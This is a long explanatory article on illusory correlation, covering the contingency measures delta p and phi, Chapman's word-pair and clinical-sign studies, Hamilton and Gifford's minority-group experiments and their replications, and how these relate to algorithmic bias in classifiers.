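# Illusory Correlation and Algorithmic Bias

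## What illusory correlation is and how an association is measured

Illusory correlation is the perception of an association between two things that are unrelated, or less related than they seem. Someone sees a series of cases and concludes that two features tend to occur together, but a count of the same cases shows little or no link. The psychologist Loren Chapman introduced the term in 1967. In 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford used it to explain how people might come to link a minority group with rare behaviour even without prior beliefs about the group. Machine learning researchers have since compared the effect with errors that computer systems make when they learn about groups from data.

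The belief that a full moon affects people's behavior is a standard example. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) cites a survey in which 49.4% of college students thought that strange occurrences such as violent crimes go with a full moon. A pooled analysis of 37 studies found no sign that people behave more oddly in one phase of the moon than in another.

Under Chapman's definition, which Watts and colleagues quote, an illusory correlation occurs when observers report a correlation between two classes of events that are actually uncorrelated, less strongly correlated than reported, or correlated in the opposite direction. Exaggerating a real correlation therefore counts as an illusory correlation. For example, severe mental illness has a weak to modest statistical relation to violence, and much of that relation comes from drug and alcohol abuse. Yet 60% of Americans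 in a 2006 survey thought people with schizophrenia were likely to be violent.

### The two-by-two table

Deciding whether a perceived association is illusory requires measuring the actual association. When each variable has two values, all the evidence fits into a table with four cells. For the moon and crime, the cells give the number of nights with a full moon and a crime, a full moon but no crime, a crime but no full moon, and neither. Each of these counts is a joint frequency, which is how often one value of the first variable occurs together with one value of the second. The row and column totals are marginal frequencies, which show how often each value occurs overall.

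The table below comes from Hamilton and Gifford's first experiment, in which people read 39 short statements, each about one act by a member of one of two invented groups. The letters label the cells.

| | Desirable acts | Undesirable acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 18 (a) | 8 (b) | 26 |
| Minority group | 9 (c) | 4 (d) | 13 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | 39 |

The minority is the smaller group and undesirable acts are the less common kind, so cell d is the rare-rare cell.

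One way to measure the association, or contingency, is to ask how likely a desirable act is in each group and subtract. The result is called delta p:

Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 18/26 − 9/13

The fraction 18/26 equals 9/13, so both groups behave well about 69% of the time and Δp is exactly zero. Knowing a person's group doesn't help you guess whether that person's act was desirable.

The other common measure is the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

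φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here the numerator is 18 × 4 − 8 × 9, or 72 − 72, so phi is zero as well. Putting the two fractions in Δp over a common denominator gives (ad − bc) / [(a + b)(c + d)], which has the same numerator as phi. The two measures are therefore always zero together and otherwise have the same sign. They can differ in size because Δp describes prediction in one direction, from group to behaviour, while phi treats the two variables alike.

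A small change to the table would produce a real association. If the majority had 20 desirable and 6 undesirable acts and the minority had 7 and 6, every row and column total would stay the same, but Δp would be 0.23 and phi 0.24. A reader of those statements who estimated the gap between the groups at 0.5 would be exaggerating a real difference, and one who thought the minority better behaved would have the direction wrong. Marginal frequencies alone therefore cannot show whether an association exists, since the same totals are compatible with no contingency and with a moderate one.

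### Why the judgment needs all four cells

In the original table, the raw counts differ even though the contingency is zero. The majority has twice as many desirable acts as the minority (18 against 9) and twice as many undesirable ones (8 against 4). Counting only the desirable acts would make the majority look better, and counting only the undesirable ones would make it look worse, because either count alone reflects the size of the groups.

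Three cells are not enough to measure the association either. If only the 18, the 8 and the 9 are known, Δp still depends on the number of undesirable minority acts. If that number is 4, there is no association. If it is 9, only half of the minority's acts are desirable and Δp is 0.19 in the majority's favour. If it is 1, then 90% of the minority's acts are desirable and Δp is −0.21.

Few people think of a relationship in this way. In *Perception of correlation reexamined*, Beyth-Marom (1982) gave 273 paid volunteers a sentence reporting a "strong relationship" between two variables in some species of animal, and asked them to pick the best of five interpretations. About half read about skin colour (dark or light) and the temperature of the animal's territory (high or low). The rest read about a symptom and a disease, each present or absent. Only 13% of the first group and 11% of the second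 chose the correct interpretation, a comparison of two conditional percentages. The most common choices were the number of confirming cases (a + d) and the excess of confirming over disconfirming cases, (a + d) − (b + c). Together these accounted for 81% of choices in the first group and 56% in the second.

The wording of the variables also affected how people interpreted a relationship. A third of the people who read about the symptom and the disease chose an interpretation that uses only one or two cells, such as "many had the symptom and the disease", compared with 6% of the colour and temperature group. When a variable's values are "present" and "absent", people seem to take a relationship between two variables to mean that the two "present" values occur together. In a further experiment, Beyth-Marom described similar traits in mice either as present or absent or with two named values,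 such as dark and light. Interpretations that use only one or two cells were again more common with the present/absent wording, at 29% against 13%.

The popular subtraction rule produces a false association when applied to the 39 statements, whose table has no contingency. For the claim that "the majority is the better group", the confirming cases are desirable majority acts and undesirable minority acts. There are 22 of these and 17 disconfirming cases, an excess of 5. Whenever the contingency is zero, this excess equals N(2p − 1)(2q − 1), where N is the number of cases, p the majority's share of them and q the share of the more common outcome. The excess is zero only if the two groups are equally large or the two outcomes equally frequent. Otherwise, the rule always associates the larger group with the more common outcome and the smaller group with the rarer one.

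This does not establish that people do this sum when they form an impression of a group. The volunteers interpreted a phrase without seeing any cases, and how people judge real cases depends heavily on the task. In 1963, the psychologist Jan Smedslund found that people relied on cell a alone, but Beyth-Marom points out that his instructions had told them to concentrate on one symptom and one diagnosis. In 1965, William Ward and Herbert Jenkins found that people's judgments improved substantially when they were given a finished table instead of a series of single cases.

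### Two forms of the effect

Illusory correlations fall into two classes, which Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, call expectancy-based and frequency-based.

In the expectation-based form, prior beliefs or the meanings of words make two things seem to go together. DeVaughn and Ah Chuen's textbook chapter *Illusory correlations* gives the example of a birthday party where children eat cake and sweets, then run around the room, and their parents blame the sugar. Studies over many years have found no link between sugar and hyperactivity, but the parents already believe there is one, and each noisy party seems to confirm it.

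The frequency-based form can arise without such a belief, from unequal frequencies alone. Bott (2020), in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference*, describes a traveller who takes the train more often than the bicycle and is late more often than on time. Suppose the traveller is late on 16 of 24 train trips and 8 of 12 bicycle trips. Both rates are two in three, but people who see frequencies like these tend to associate the frequent option with the frequent outcome, and so conclude that the train makes them late. Real travellers may already have opinions about trains. Hamilton and Gifford avoided this problem by calling their groups simply A and B, so that no reader could have a stereotype about either.

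Many writers call this second form "distinctiveness-based", after Hamilton and Gifford's explanation that rare events are remembered better because they stand out. That name implies a particular cause, but later experiments reopened the question of what the cause is. The term "frequency-based" describes only the conditions.

Chapman's definition of "illusory correlation" does not mention rarity, although popular summaries often say that Chapman coined the term for the overestimation of links between rare or striking events. Chapman's word lists included a few unusually long words, chosen to stand out, but as DeVaughn and Ah Chuen describe, they also included pairs with related meanings, such as fork and knife, and people overestimated both kinds. Harris (1981), in *Frequency Judgments for Related and Unrelated Events*, presents Chapman's finding as an overestimation of related pairs such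 as bacon and eggs, which is not a striking combination. The emphasis on rarity comes mainly from the work on groups nine years after Chapman's.

Calling a correlation "illusory" also assumes a correct answer to compare it with. In the experiments, that answer usually comes from the cases people saw. But 39 statements about two groups are a sample, and equal rates in a sample do not guarantee equal rates in the groups. Costello and Watts argue from this that the frequency-based judgment is not an error.

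### Algorithmic bias, in the data and in the learner

Algorithmic bias, in the broad sense, means systematic differences in how a computer system treats groups, whether they come from its data or from how it learns. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) defines it as systematic modelling errors that produce worse predictions for historically disadvantaged communities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for harms that arise in building and testing a model even when the dataset itself is unbiased.

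Besides using different wording, researchers disagree about whether anything except data can be at fault. In 2020, a system sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, responded that such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that this explanation leaves out the procedure. Toronto-area school boards, for example, filled online classes in alphabetical order while they were short of teachers. Although there was nothing wrong with the list of names, this procedure made pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, wait an extra two weeks for lessons.

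Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, separate two sources of bias in classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. Negative legacy is bias already in the training data because of poor sampling, wrong labels or past discrimination. Underestimation occurs when the classifier predicts an infrequent outcome for a minority group less often than the data warrant. Cunningham and Delany think the data are at fault in most cases. Fixing one source can leave the other in place. For example, *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a classifier that reproduces its data faithfully will reproduce any discrimination recorded there. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) also covers data bias and bias from engineering decisions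 under separate headings.

The 39 statements make it possible to tell whether an association comes from the data or from the learner. If someone had recorded the minority's bad acts more diligently than the majority's, the table would contain an association before learning began. With counts of 18, 8, 9 and 4, it contains none, so any difference between the groups in a learner's estimates must come from the learner, including whatever it brought to the task.

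That difference need not take the form found in people. Cunningham and Delany compare underestimation with illusory correlation and observe that the two have opposite effects in the rare-rare cell, where people overstate the rare outcome for the minority and the classifiers understate it. A learner can even distort the rare outcome without creating any association. A program that labelled every act desirable would be right about 27 of the 39 statements and would treat the groups identically, with a Δp of zero, but it would miss all 12 undesirable acts. Delta p therefore has to be read together with the estimated rate of each outcome in each group. For both people and machines, the question is which learners infer an association from a table that has none, or only a weak one, and in which direction.

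## Experiments with word pairs and clinical tests

Chapman's 1967 experiment used only pairs of words, one on the left and one on the right. In the set that Harris describes, the left-hand word was boat, lion, bacon or blossoms, and the right-hand word was tiger, eggs or notebook. Chapman showed all twelve possible pairs equally often, so each right-hand word accompanied "bacon" a third of the time. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) point out in *Availability* that Chapman had told the students in advance that they would have to report how often each word had appeared with each of the others.

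Afterwards the students saw each left-hand word and estimated the percentage of times each right-hand word had appeared with it. The correct answer was always 33%. On the first test, their estimates for the related pairs, lion with tiger and bacon with eggs, were too high by about 10%. If that means percentage points, the typical estimate was near 43%. A student who overestimated bacon with eggs by ten points, and whose three estimates for bacon added up to 100%, must have underestimated its pairings with tiger and notebook by a combined ten points.

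Chapman used three sets of this kind. DeVaughn and Ah Chuen count 36 pairs in all, six with related meanings and three made of unusually long words. In the set above, the long pair is blossoms and notebook. Students thought it appeared more often than boat and notebook, although blossoms are no more related to notebooks than boats are. Chapman attributed this to the distinctiveness of long words, an idea that Hamilton and Gifford later applied to groups.

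W. R. Hartsough challenged the effect of related meanings, reporting that stronger associations went with weaker illusory correlations. Lang, Raulin and Chapman (1978) tried to explain this result in *Illusory correlation and associative strength of words*. Their 155 undergraduates did show an illusory correlation between a word and the colour it calls to mind.

### Signs that clinicians and students both saw

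Chapman thought that the error mattered most in clinical work, where psychologists interpret a patient's test responses. One such test was the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949. The patient draws a person in pencil on a blank sheet, and the psychologist looks for signs of personality or illness in the drawing. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) cites a survey that ranked it and the Rorschach inkblot test as the two most widely used psychological tests.

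In 1967 Loren Chapman and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. (Some later papers credit this study to Loren Chapman's solo paper of the same year, which is about word pairs.) The clinicians largely agreed with one another. According to Watts and colleagues, 91% said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness and 82% that a large or emphasised head is related to intelligence. Many earlier studies had looked for these links and failed to find them.

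The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms, and the Chapmans assigned them at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any symptom. The students nevertheless reported the same signs as the clinicians, linking odd eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with concern about manliness. A separate group had rated how strongly each symptom made them think of different parts of the body, and suspiciousness made them think most strongly of the eyes.

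This result shows that someone with no training can "discover" the same associations between signs and symptoms in material that does not contain them, which makes clinical experience much weaker evidence for the signs. It doesn't prove that each clinician arrived at the signs by misreading patients, because a clinician could have learned them from the test's manuals.

In the first version, students saw each drawing for 30 seconds. The illusion was no smaller in two variations described in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000), one in which students went through the drawings once a day for three days and another in which they could look for as long as they wished. It persisted even when the Chapmans arranged the material so that the sign and the symptom appeared together less often than expected by chance.

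Training may make people more prone to illusory correlation. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that scores people on scales such as depression. Students studied scale names paired with ten statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". No statement occurred more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates saw a link for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the test saw a link for nine.

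Fear can produce illusory correlations, as professional knowledge can. In a 1989 experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook, women looked at slides of snakes or spiders mixed with slides of mushrooms and flowers. A tone, an electric shock or nothing followed each slide, and all three outcomes were equally common after every kind of slide. Women with a strong fear of the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed the animal slides, and their estimates were higher than those of women with little fear.

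### Real associations that people miss

In 1969 the Chapmans turned to the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in a series of inkblots. They asked clinicians which responses indicated homosexuality. The American Psychiatric Association's 1968 diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a disorder, and the study reflected the assumption of the time that it was a condition for a test to detect. Most of the clinicians named responses that mentioned feminine clothing, the anus, genitals or figures of uncertain sex. Students who saw made-up test records, in which these responses were unrelated to the diagnosis, reported the same signs.

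The 1969 paper described illusory correlation as "an obstacle to the use of valid psychodiagnostic signs", where a valid sign is a response that is actually correlated with the diagnosis. Tversky and Kahneman report that the illusion kept the Chapmans' judges from detecting correlations that were present in the material. Harris's summary of this research similarly says that people gave high estimates for the pairings they expected, even when the true correlation was zero or negative, and tended to ignore those they did not expect. Golding and Rorer repeated the Rorschach task in 1972 and found that the bias resisted intensive training.

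A prior belief can make people see a link that doesn't exist and overlook a real one. The second error is harder to notice in practice, because people don't look for a sign that seems to make no sense.

King and Koehler's handwriting experiments show roughly how strong an association can be while people who don't expect it barely notice it. Graphologists claim to read personality from handwriting, and companies, particularly in France, have used them to choose staff. A pooled analysis of more than 200 studies found a correlation of about 0.12 between handwriting and personality when all the writers copied the same text, and weak studies may have inflated even that figure.

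In the first experiment, 78 students who knew nothing of graphology spent 15 minutes with a casebook of 40 handwriting samples, each beside a personality profile that supposedly described the writer. King and Koehler had made up the profiles and paired them with the samples at random. Half of the students got a second casebook with every score reversed, so any accidental correlation in one was reversed in the other. The students then rated how strongly a handwriting feature and a personality dimension were related in 84 pairings, from 0 (no relation) to 4 in either direction. Eighty other students had rated how close the words themselves were in meaning, without knowing that the study involved handwriting.

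The two groups' average judgments correlated at 0.83, although the groups should have disagreed or reported no links if the students had relied on the casebooks. The accidental correlations explained almost none of the variation in the judgments, while closeness of meaning explained a further 39% of it in one group and 44% in the other. For all six links that King and Koehler had taken from graphology handbooks, the students' judgments agreed with the graphologists'.

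A sceptic could object that students who face 84 questions feel obliged to report something and, when they see nothing, fall back on what sounds right. The same objection applies to the Chapmans' drawings. King and Koehler therefore ran a second experiment, with 58 new students and casebooks that contained real correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. In each casebook, two of these correlations agreed with the graphologists' claims and two contradicted them. For instance, large handwriting went with modesty.

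The table combines both experiments. Each figure averages the judgments for the two ends of a handwriting dimension, such as small and large writing. Positive numbers mean students saw the link that graphologists claim, and negative numbers mean they saw the opposite.

| Claimed link | Strong correlation against the claim | No correlation | Strong correlation in line with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
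| Fast writing, impulsive | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| Large writing, egotistical | −0.50 | 1.30 | 1.93 |
| Expansive writing, extroverted | −0.12 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| Rising lines, optimistic | −0.02 | 0.76 | 1.04 |

An unbiased reader's figures would be about equally far from zero in the first and last columns, with opposite signs. King and Koehler say that, apart from writing speed, students could generally identify the direction of a correlation that ran against the claim. That seems generous for spacing and slope, where the average judgment was close to zero even though the correlation was nearly perfect. For speed, the contrary evidence had almost no effect. Students whose casebook showed that fast writers were cautious called them impulsive almost as firmly as students whose casebook showed no relationship.

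Part of the reason may be that speed is hard to see in a finished page. Ten raters agreed less about it than about size or slope, and an ambiguous feature leaves more room to see what one expects. The words for speed were also the closest in meaning to the personality terms. Students still took in the evidence for the other three links, since their judgments changed a lot between the first column and the last. The meaning of the words shifted where those judgments started.

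### Stereotypes and the weather

The Chapmans used clinical material, but the same method works with ordinary beliefs about people. In 1980 David Hamilton and Terrence Rose gave 20 men and 16 women sentences that described members of different occupations. Some adjectives fitted a stereotype, such as "timid" or "perfectionist" for accountants, "wealthy" or "thoughtful" for doctors, and "talkative" or "enthusiastic" for salesmen. Others, such as "courteous" and "boring", fitted none of the occupations. A parallel set described librarians, stewardesses and waitresses. Each adjective described each occupation equally often, yet the readers overestimated how often the stereotyped adjectives had described the matching occupation.

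DeVaughn and Ah Chuen describe a second experiment, in which the neutral adjectives appeared with an occupation more often than the stereotyped ones did. Readers still associated the stereotyped adjectives more with the group. As with the handwriting, their beliefs outweighed a real difference in the evidence.

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky studied the belief that arthritis pain follows the weather. King and Koehler cite their study as another case of people seeing a systematic relationship where none exists. It extends the effect to patients who can observe their own joints every day rather than relying on a psychologist's case records.

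### Ease of recall as an explanation

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one demonstration, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, occurs more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

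On this account, the mental link between two things gets a little stronger each time they occur together. A strong link is therefore a fair clue that they have often occurred together, and people use it to judge how often they did. But links also have other sources. People already associated bacon with eggs before the experiment, and two conspicuously long words may become linked quickly because they stand out. People can't tell how much of a link's strength came from the list, so they overestimate how often both kinds of pair appeared.

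Tversky and Kahneman played 98 people a recording of twenty word pairs. Each second word followed a related first word and an unrelated one equally often, so "fork" came after "knife" as often as it came after "head". One group was given the first words and asked to recall the second. For pairs heard three times, they recalled 85% of the related ones and 41% of the unrelated ones. A separate group judged whether each pair had occurred two or three times, and gave higher estimates for the related pairs.

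A further study used related pairs of personality traits, such as "alert" and "witty", and unrelated pairs, such as "eager" and "careful". People recalled 41% of the related partners and 19% of the unrelated ones, and again judged the related pairs more frequent. Tversky and Kahneman describe this bias as slight but highly systematic. The gap in recall was large and the gap in judged frequency small, so recall can hardly be the only basis for these judgments.

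King and Koehler suggest other mechanisms that could work alongside availability. The meaning of the words may affect which links people think to check, how they read an ambiguous drawing, or how much weight they give to cases that fit. Availability explains the word-pair results well, since a printed word leaves nothing to interpret. Drawings and handwriting need a good deal of interpretation, so the error may begin before memory is involved.

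### Inflated estimates or insensitive ones

In a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Harris argued that Chapman's finding reflects people being less sensitive to how often related pairs occur, so their estimates stay closer to the average for the whole list. Most researchers had interpreted the finding to mean that people raise their estimates for related pairs, whatever the true frequency.

The two descriptions are easy to confuse. Suppose the average pair accounts for 50% of a word's appearances. Suppose also that for each point of change in the true value, estimates move 0.6 points for related pairs and 0.9 for unrelated pairs. At a true value of 25%, the estimates are 35% for related pairs and 27.5% for unrelated ones, which looks like a bias in favour of related pairs. At 75%, the order reverses, with estimates of 65% and 72.5%. Chapman tested only one value, 33%, and so could not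 have seen the reversal.

Harris tested a wider range of pairing frequencies. Each word in a long list appeared eight times, and it appeared with a given partner 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time. Half of the 48 students expected a question about pairings, and half expected only a memory test. Averaged over all frequencies, students who expected a memory test estimated 45.6% for related pairs and 42.1% for unrelated pairs, while those who expected the pairing question estimated 47.3% and 43.5%. At the higher frequencies, however, both groups gave lower estimates for related pairs than for unrelated pairs.

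In an earlier experiment, 85 students said which of two pairs had occurred more often. When the two pairs had occurred equally often, the students chose the related pair in 64% of comparisons if they had seen neither pair, but in only 34% if they had seen each pair twice. Across all comparisons, they chose related pairs 1,328 times and unrelated pairs 1,392 times. A general tendency to overestimate how often related pairs occurred would not produce these results.

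Harris also found the inflation under two conditions. Students overestimated the related pairs if they had earlier looked for differences between the two words of each pair, or if they had to recall the second word before estimating. The availability account predicts the second result. Harris argued that people who see a complete pair on the test sheet don't need to recall anything.

Harris's thesis gives good grounds for dropping the word "grossly" and for doubting that the bias is the same at all frequencies, but it does not remove the illusory correlation. In the part of the experiment closest to Chapman's, each word appeared twice with each of four partners, so the true value was 25%. Students gave 37.3% for related pairs and 26.1% for unrelated ones, a gap about the same size as Chapman's. Harris accepts that overestimating an association may be the more serious mistake in a clinic,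 where the true association is often zero.

Insensitivity also explains the handwriting results poorly. If people were just less responsive to links that make sense, they should have been less impressed by a nearly perfect correlation when it agreed with the words than when it did not, but they were far more impressed. Harris's account may well be right about counting repeated word pairs, which is a different task from relating two graded qualities, as in the handwriting experiment.

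### When relying on a prior belief is reasonable

People usually have good reason to use what they already know when they interpret new evidence. Bacon and eggs often go together at breakfast, so a person who no longer remembers a word list well can reasonably use that association to guess how the words were paired. Chapman arranged the list in the experiment so that this guess would be wrong.

Whether people should draw on prior beliefs depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether waitresses are busy people can reasonably combine the forty sentences with their own experience of restaurants. But Hamilton and Rose asked only how often an adjective had described a group in the sentences, and King and Koehler told their students to judge only by the casebook and set aside their own experience and opinions. For questions like these, prior beliefs can at best fill in for what people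 don't remember.

There is also a right and a wrong way to combine belief with evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the association exists, divided by its probability if it does not. Imagine a clinician who gives odds of 3 to 1 that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, and who then sees a batch of drawings with no such pattern. Evidence like that should count against the belief. If the ratio is one half, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and a second batch brings them to 0.75 to 1.

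If the clinician reads the drawings in light of the belief, seems to see the pattern, and takes the ratio to be 2, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and then to 12 to 1. The clinician has counted the belief twice, first as the starting point and then as if it were evidence. This double counting is the main danger in the Chapmans' results, and it gets worse when someone records such judgments as facts, for instance as labels for training a classifier.

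The starting odds also need a basis. Clinicians relied on the eyes and the head as signs after many studies had failed to confirm them. King and Koehler's students had less basis for their beliefs. None reported knowing the graphologists' claims, and the main link between large handwriting and a large ego is a figure of speech. Yet their belief about fast writers survived forty cases with a correlation of 0.98 in the opposite direction. A belief would have to start close to certainty to survive that, and nothing the students knew about handwriting could have justified such certainty.

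## Experiments with majority and minority groups

The associations found with word pairs, drawings and handwriting all had a source outside the experiment, such as the meaning of a word. In 1976, Hamilton and Gifford tested whether a bias against a group could arise without such a source. McGarty (2012) recounts in *Stereotyping and prejudice* that psychologists of that decade had started to think of people as faulty processors of information, who make mistakes because their capacity is limited. If so, people might form a bad opinion of a minority without hostility or inherited prejudice, simply because the groups differ in size.

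### Hamilton and Gifford's two experiments

In the first experiment, people read the 39 statements whose counts were 18, 8, 9 and 4. Group A was larger than group B, and the experimenters described the statements as a random sample from each. Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes*, a revision guide for school students, says there were 40 readers, half men and half women.

Hamilton and Gifford then measured the readers' impressions in three ways. The readers saw each act again without the group named and said whether a member of A or B had done it. They estimated how often each group had behaved badly. They also rated both groups on desirable and undesirable traits.

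All three measures favoured group A. From one of them, Costello and Watts calculate that the readers estimated the share of desirable acts at 0.66 for A and 0.56 for B. The true share was 0.69 for both, so the perceived Δp was 0.10 instead of zero. These estimates correspond to between five and six undesirable acts for the minority instead of four, and about nine for the majority instead of eight. Neeson gives average trait ratings of 6.7 for A and 6.0 for B on the desirable traits, and 4.4 for A and 5.6 for B on the undesirable ones.

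Several things besides the unequal frequencies could have produced this result. People may distrust small groups in general. They also tend to like what they have seen more often (the mere-exposure effect), and the participants had seen twice as much of A. The participants might also have preferred the letter A to the letter B.

The second experiment tested whether readers simply disliked small groups or liked familiar ones. It made undesirable acts common and desirable acts rare, again in equal proportions for both groups. Readers with either bias should still have preferred the majority. Instead, they associated the minority with desirable behaviour and judged it more favourably, which dislike of minorities cannot explain. In both experiments, people associated the smaller group with the rarer kind of act, whether it was desirable or undesirable.

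Applying these experimental results to everyday prejudice requires two further assumptions. The first is that people meet members of a minority less often than members of the majority. This is true of most people, but not of the minority's own members, who may see each other often. The second is that bad behaviour is rarer than good. Where both assumptions hold, illusory correlation works against minorities.

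### How far the result extends

The effect also appears with more than two groups, and with things other than people. Costello and Watts describe a 2013 experiment by Van Rooy and colleagues with four groups. Three of the groups had two desirable acts for every undesirable one, but the largest was described in 24 statements, the next in 12 and the third in 6. Readers estimated the share of undesirable acts at 0.38 for the largest group and 0.47 for each of the other two. Other researchers found the same kind of association between shapes and colours, and between types of coin and the marks on them.

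Illusory correlations seem to depend on whether people are judging a group or an individual. In *Illusory Correlation in the Perception of Individuals and Groups*, Sanbonmatsu, Sherman and Hamilton (1987) made one target stand out from the rest. Readers associated the target more strongly with the infrequent kind of behaviour when it was a group, but with the frequent kind when it was an individual. Results about groups therefore can't simply be applied to impressions of individuals.

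Brian Mullen and Craig Johnson pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which later researchers regularly cite as evidence that the effect is robust. They also found that the effect grows with the load on memory. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) followed this up by measuring working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The effect was stronger in people with less working memory and when readers had to do a demanding second task at the same time. Short-term memory, the capacity to store information without working on it, made no such difference.

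### Political views and moral values

Two experiments with the standard 39 statements tested whether some kinds of people are more prone to the effect than others. Carraro, Negri and colleagues (2014) studied 123 students in Padua for *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology*. A typical statement described Jim, a member of one of the groups, giving up his seat to an elderly lady. Each statement stayed on the screen for seven seconds.

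The effect was large. The students thought that 59% of the minority's acts and 39% of the majority's were bad, but the true figure was 31% for both. When they assigned the acts to the two groups from memory, their answers implied an average phi of 0.21.

Carraro and colleagues also asked the students for their views on twelve topics, including immigration and adoption by gay couples. Students one standard deviation to the conservative side of the average put the minority's share of bad acts 26 percentage points above the majority's. Students equally far to the liberal side showed the same bias, but the gap was about half as large, at 13 points. The more conservative students were conservative only relative to a liberal sample, since they scored about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is the midpoint.

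Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2017), in *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*, did not find this link with politics. They showed 240 students in Barcelona 39 faces of residents of two city districts, each with a sentence about something the person had done. The students estimated the share of bad acts at 52% for the smaller district and 44% for the larger. The size of this gap did not correlate significantly with their answers to a 24-item political questionnaire.

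In the Barcelona study, the strength of the illusory correlation was related to how much importance students gave to loyalty to their own group, one of five moral values that Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia measured. The correlation was 0.19, so loyalty accounts for about 4% of the variation between students, and it appeared in the estimates but not in the ratings of the districts. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia had also looked at the results from the first 132 volunteers before deciding to recruit more, which makes chance findings more likely. Castelli and Carraro had already found a stronger effect in conservatives before the Padua study, so two studies from one research group support a political link, while the Barcelona study does not and is the only evidence for a link with loyalty. Neither politics nor loyalty is yet an established source of the differences between people.

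The gap also differed in size between the two studies, at 20 points in Padua and 8 in Barcelona. The group labels may partly explain this. In Padua the majority was always group A, as it was in Hamilton and Gifford's first experiment, while in Barcelona the labels changed at random from one student to the next. The effect is strong when the minority has a rare letter such as X or Z and the majority a common one such as S or T, and it shrinks or disappears when the letters are swapped. The labels A and B also influence it. A preference for the letter A would not explain why Hamilton and Gifford's readers judged the majority less favorably in their second experiment, but it could have enlarged the gap in the first experiment and in Padua.

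### Four large preregistered experiments

Most of these studies had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants. The most demanding test was *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation* (2021), in which Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues ran four online experiments and analysed the answers of about 5,900 volunteers. They registered the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment in advance, so they could not adjust these to suit the results.

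The volunteers read 36 statements about two groups with invented names, the Niffians and the Laapians. Of these, 24 described one group and 12 the other, with the larger group chosen at random. For half of the volunteers, two thirds of each group's acts were good, and for the other half, two thirds were bad. The design combined both of Hamilton and Gifford's experiments and controlled for familiarity and the names. Afterwards the volunteers rated both groups on six traits, such as friendliness, and estimated how much of each group's behaviour had been good.

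The table shows the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Positive numbers mean the difference was in the direction Hamilton and Gifford found, and "ns" marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Liking, good acts common | Liking, bad acts common | Estimates, good acts common | Estimates, bad acts common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
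| 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 (ns) | −0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.02 (ns) | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 (ns) | 0.11 (ns) | 0.39 |

When good acts were common, volunteers liked the majority better in all four experiments. When bad acts were common, they leaned towards the minority every time, but the difference was clearly more than chance in only two experiments. The experiments therefore support Hamilton and Gifford's reversal, though it was weaker than the preference for the majority.

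The preference is also small. When good acts were common, the volunteers rated the majority between 0.1 and 0.2 points above the minority on an eight-point scale. The gap was 0.9 points among the students in Padua, who rated almost the same six traits on an eight-point scale. The studies differed in reading time as well as labels. The online volunteers had four or five seconds per statement instead of seven, and some in the first two experiments reported that they could not finish reading every statement.

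The estimates are harder to interpret. In the first two experiments with good acts common, the volunteers gave the minority the higher share of good acts, the opposite of the classic result. Van Dessel and colleagues suspect that their question caused this, because it asked for the number of good acts in each group. Someone who has no idea and answers "ten" for both groups implies shares of 42% for the group with 24 statements and 83% for the group with 12. For the last two experiments, they replaced the question with a slider from 0% to 100%. The reversed result disappeared, but the classic result appeared only when bad acts were common.

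This difficulty also affects the earlier studies. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia asked how many of the majority's 26 sentences and the minority's 13 had described bad behaviour, and Carraro and colleagues also asked for numbers of bad acts. A student who answered "six" for both groups would have given the majority 23% and the minority 46%. That would look like an illusory correlation, but the student would only have failed to allow for group size. We don't know how much of the reported gap comes from such answers. They can't explain the whole effect, because rating how much one likes a group involves no such arithmetic. Nor does assigning acts to groups, a task Van Dessel and colleagues did not test.

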